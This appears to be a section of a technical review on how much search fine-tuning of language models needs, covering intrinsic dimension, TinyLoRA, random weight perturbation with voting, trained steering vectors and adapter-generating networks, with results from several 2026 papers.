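The finished deltas are five to seven times less aligned with the margin than the first step on insecure code, though the comparison isn't exact because the finished deltas come from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. The drop may occur partly because, as in the quadratic example, later steps move the weights mostly along other directions once training has reduced the error along the steepest ones. The finished deltas may still have had a large effect on the margin despite the low cosine, because even a small component of a large weight change can have a large effect.

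### Preparing a model for a single step

A single step can do more if earlier training has prepared the model for it. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) notes that the raw gradient on a document mainly helps the model reproduce the document's wording. Its method therefore trains an adapter's starting weights and step sizes in advance, so that one step on a passage also helps the model answer questions about it.

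*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) similarly trains a model so that later gradient updates imitate the effect of adding new information to the prompt. The model could then answer questions about a passage after a single update. In the paper's tests, gradient updates recovered some, and occasionally all, of the prompt's benefit. In both methods, the final step is quick to compute because much of the search already happened during the training that prepared the model.

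## How much searching does fine-tuning need?

The amount of searching in fine-tuning depends on whether we measure it by the number of free parameters, the number of steps or trials, the information taken from the examples, or the distance the weights move.

### Four measures that can disagree

In one small search, a dial has 1,024 positions and only one works. Each trial reveals only whether the current position is right. The right position is next to the starting one, but the searcher doesn't know that. In a second search, a device has 999 switches and works whenever more than half are on. In a third, 999 weights each have a target value, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum.

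| Search | Free parameters | Steps or trials | Information | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial, random guesses | 1 | about 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 position |
| Switches, random guesses | 999 | about 2 | 1 bit | about 500 switches |
| Weights, gradient step | 999 | 1 | 999 derivatives | any |

If a fraction p of candidates works, random guessing takes about 1/p trials on average, and the choice carries log₂(1/p) bits. For the dial, p is 1/1,024, which gives 10 bits. If one candidate in 100 worked, the search would take about 100 trials and the choice would carry 6.6 bits. This rule doesn't apply to gradient descent, because each step provides much more information than whether one candidate works.

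### Intrinsic dimension

Early work on this question counted free parameters. Researchers draw a random matrix P once, keep the original weights θ₀ fixed and train only a short vector z:

```
θ = θ₀ + Pz
```

A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest dimension of z that reaches a chosen share of full performance. Li and colleagues measured it in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning language models in 2020. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) summarizes the later result as showing that fine-tuning often succeeds within a surprisingly small random subspace.

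An example with three weights shows why this can happen. Suppose a task only requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 6. The solutions form a plane, and almost any line through the starting point (0, 0, 0) crosses it, so training one number, the position along the line, is enough. But the crossing may be far away. A line along (1, 1, 1) reaches the plane at (2, 2, 2), a distance of about 3.5, while a line along (1, −1, 0.1) reaches it at (60, −60, 6), a distance of about 85. A low intrinsic dimension means that the task puts few constraints on the weights, but a solution may still be far away or take many training steps to find.

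### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a matrix W with

```
W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ
```

Here UΣVᵀ contains the two strongest singular components of W, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share, so thirteen trained numbers can change billions of weights.

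GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

The 13 parameters take up 208 bits when stored as 16-bit numbers, but finding them took 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times, with four sampled answers per problem each time. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best.

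They argue that rewards suit small adapters because each reward carries at most one bit of information, about correctness. A written solution also contains many details that don't affect the answer, and supervised training pushes the adapter to store them all. Those details can be essential when the model lacks the procedure, as with the spatial questions, where a rank-one adapter succeeded when trained on worked solutions.

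*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compress what a model learned, because a shorter description allows a tighter guarantee about its performance on new problems.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Another of Morris and colleagues' comparisons takes its baselines from an earlier study. There, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters raises its score to 91.8%. On MATH-500, training 13 parameters raises its score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full fine-tuning. In *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), even ordinary LoRA raised this model's MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points.

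The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had more room to improve. GRPO raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with four parameters, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with 81 million, so 256 parameters gave about 59% of the largest gain. In the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, GRPO with up to four parameters gained at most 1.9 points.

Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier candidates and uses it to choose the next one. With up to four parameters, Bayesian optimization generally matched or beat GRPO. Averaged over four model families, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 sampled answers, or roughly eight candidates, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000 answers.

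This comparison somewhat favored Bayesian optimization, which directly optimized accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token. The tests used the same condition, and GRPO can't optimize for it directly. The final gains were also small, at 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500. With 256 parameters, Bayesian optimization fell 4.7 points behind GRPO on MATH-500 in the two Qwen 7B models tested. A small number of scores is enough to tune a few parameters, but gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows.

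Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance. This difference supports their explanation, because if training 13 parameters taught a model mathematics from scratch, it would probably work about as well in Llama as in Qwen.

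Knowing that a small delta exists also isn't enough to find it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter with 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base model could match a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL). But the RL-trained model was the adapter's teacher, so most of the search had already taken place.

### Simple deltas that formulas miss

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained an even simpler change, which adds one constant vector per layer at every token. Average accuracy over 17 tasks and 18 models was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the unedited models. Adila and colleagues had found that constant vectors fell a few points short of full fine-tuning, so whether they match LoRA may depend on the tasks or the training setup.

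Gröger and colleagues then compared trained vectors with vectors calculated from activations, adding both at the same place. They tested nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. The trained vectors scored 0.68 out of 1 on average, while the best of three kinds of calculated vector, including a difference of means, scored 0.17. They chose the strength of the calculated vectors using held-out examples, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the gap. As in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on Llama, the delta was simple, but finding it still took training.

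A typical trained vector kept at least 90% of its gain when rotated by up to 34 degrees. This range is much smaller than it may look, because in a space of 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10²⁵⁰ comes within 34 degrees of a given one. If a behavior required a vector that close to the trained one, random guessing in that space would almost certainly never find one.

The flexibility a delta needs also depends on what the model has learned. Gröger and colleagues took OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, at different stages of pretraining and trained it to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. After nine billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of the scripts, while constant vectors produced only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors were enough for 38 to 41.

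### Random changes near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola asked whether blind guessing works on the weights themselves. They added random noise ε to all the weights θ of a pretrained model and measured what they call solution density:

```
δ(m) = probability that  score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m
```

One experiment tested 500 random weight changes on each of several Qwen2.5 models. The density is the share of these changes that achieve a required improvement, m. On GSM8K with m = 0, the density rose from 0% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% in the 32-billion-parameter one. At 64%, a random search needs about 1.6 trials on average to find a successful change, and selecting one takes only 0.64 bits of information.

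However, matching the original score is an easy test. If noise left a model's ability unchanged, its measured score would still vary by chance and would match or exceed the original about half the time. Density may therefore rise with model size partly because larger models tolerate noise better. Tolerance isn't the whole explanation, though, because density still rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a real improvement, such as five percentage points.

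RandOpt tests 5,000 noisy copies of a model on 200 training problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new problem by vote. On Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%, while GRPO with the same training compute reached 83.2%. But the GRPO model gave only one answer per problem, so it didn't benefit from voting.

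Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In a separate run on GSM8K, RandOpt corrected 31.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers. In about three fifths of these cases, the original answer already had the right number, but in a format that the strict checker rejected.

A permanent edit has to be a single set of weights, and the best single copy scored much lower than the vote. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, compare the two using Gan and Isola's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH-500, the vote scored 59.7%, the best copy 48.5% and the original model 43.2%. On GSM8K, the vote scored 76.4%, the best copy 67.9% and the original model 58.8%. Cendra and colleagues also point out that testing 5,000 copies on 200 problems requires generating a million answers.

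They tried to test fewer candidates by using Bayesian optimization in a random 64-dimensional subspace. On Countdown and GSM8K, the best of 200 guided candidates roughly matched or beat the best of 1,000 random ones. On MATH-500, the guided search raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the selection problems from 58.0% to 63.8%, but its accuracy on the test problems fell from 41.0% to 40.4%.

The guided search was fitting noise in the selection problems. With 200 problems and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically shifts a score by 2.8 points, so the best of many equally good candidates can look several points better than it is. In one GSM8K run, the last eight points gained on the selection problems brought no improvement on the test. At that point, adding examples was more useful than running more trials, and increasing the selection set from 200 to 1,000 problems raised the worst run from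 about 68.2% to 70.6%.

### Voting without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from RandOpt. They then kept the model's weights frozen and instead gave each voter a fixed set of random adjustments to its token scores. As before, they used training problems to select the best 50 voters. The table gives percent accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

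| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Selected noisy copies averaged into one model | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Vote of selected noisy copies | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Vote of the original model's own sampled answers | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Vote with random token adjustments, weights frozen | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |

The voting method selected its noisy copies from 5,000 candidates, while the frozen version selected from 1,000. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 candidates and used the original test settings, the two methods' scores were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

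Sampling several answers from the original model and voting did about as well on Countdown and GSM8K. Selection mattered more in weaker models, whose wrong answers could outvote the right ones. Averaging the selected copies into one model gave almost no improvement, but this is a harsh test because averaging 50 independent noise vectors also makes the noise about seven times smaller.

In strong models, the right answer was already frequent enough for voting to select it, so most of the large gains from random search don't show that good single deltas are common near the pretrained weights. The best single copies do show that some helpful deltas are easy to find, but their gains were smaller.

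For more specific behaviors, random search often found nothing. Gröger and colleagues repeated it on their nine behaviors in 18 models, and only eight models showed a lasting improvement on at least one behavior. They also measured how far they could rotate or rescale each trained vector without losing half its gain. Random search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the least room, and it succeeded 17% of the time in the quarter with the most.

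### Where trained deltas point

Unlike random changes, trained deltas favor some directions over others. Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 pairs of models before and after alignment training, which uses examples of good responses or people's preferences. They measured how much of each delta lay in certain directions, relative to a randomly oriented delta.

In the 50 directions along which the layer's input activations vary most, the deltas for the query and key matrices had 2.08 times the share of squared size that a random delta would have. That is still a small part of the delta. In a model of width 4,096, a random delta would have 1.2% of its squared size in 50 directions, so 2.08 times that is about 2.5%. The deltas for the write matrices were close to random, with 1.10 times the expected share in the 50 directions that affect token scores most.

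The gradient formula δaᵀ explains the difference. For a query or key matrix, the activation a comes from the residual stream, so the stream's strongest directions also appear in the gradient. For a write matrix, the error signal δ comes from the residual stream instead. Ruscio and Thompson found that δ was also concentrated in a few directions, but these were mostly not the ones with the largest effect on token scores.

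Part of a trained delta's shape comes from the optimizer rather than the examples, and a constructed edit does not need to reproduce that part. In short training runs on Pythia-410M, the share of the raw query and key gradients in the main input directions was 7.6 to 10 times what would be expected at random. Adam's rescaling reduced this to between 3.1 and 5.9 times, whereas adding up the plain gradient steps would have kept it between 7.4 and 10.8 times.

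Ruscio and Thompson also trained LoRA adapters that were each confined to one group of matrices and had the same number of trainable parameters. The table shows the reduction in loss on held-out examples.

| Matrices trained | Loss reduction (nats) | Share of the gain from training all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.205 | 83% |
| Attention output and MLP output | 0.244 | 98% |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 | 101% |
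| All groups | 0.248 | 100% |

Deltas in different groups change none of the same weights, so their cosine similarity is zero, yet each recovers most or all of the gain. So if a formula fails to reproduce one trained delta, that doesn't show that the delta was hard to find.

Comparing what deltas do to the activations may be more informative. Gröger and colleagues measured the average change that LoRA made to the residual stream and compared it with the constant vectors they had trained separately. The cosine similarity averaged 0.64 over the 17 tasks, versus 0.06 for an adapter with random weights. Much of the two methods' effect is therefore the same, even though they change the model in different places.

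### Networks that write adapters

The search can also happen in advance, as it did for the models prepared to learn from a single gradient step. A network can learn to generate an adapter's weights from a task description. Training this network requires many tasks and gradient steps, but it can then produce each adapter without new optimization.

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) built such a system for small jobs that are hard to write as exact rules, such as repairing malformed data files or picking out important lines in a log. They trained a compiler, a four-billion-parameter network, on ten million examples. The compiler turns a description of the job into an adapter for a frozen Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. With these adapters, the small model performed as well as a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while using about one fiftieth of the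 memory.

The compiler produces a new delta without any gradient steps on the small model, much as analytic construction would. But the compiler, which takes the place of a formula, is a network with four billion parameters, and finding those parameters took a large search. Its ten million training examples would average 1,000 per job over 10,000 jobs, and fewer as people used it for more jobs.
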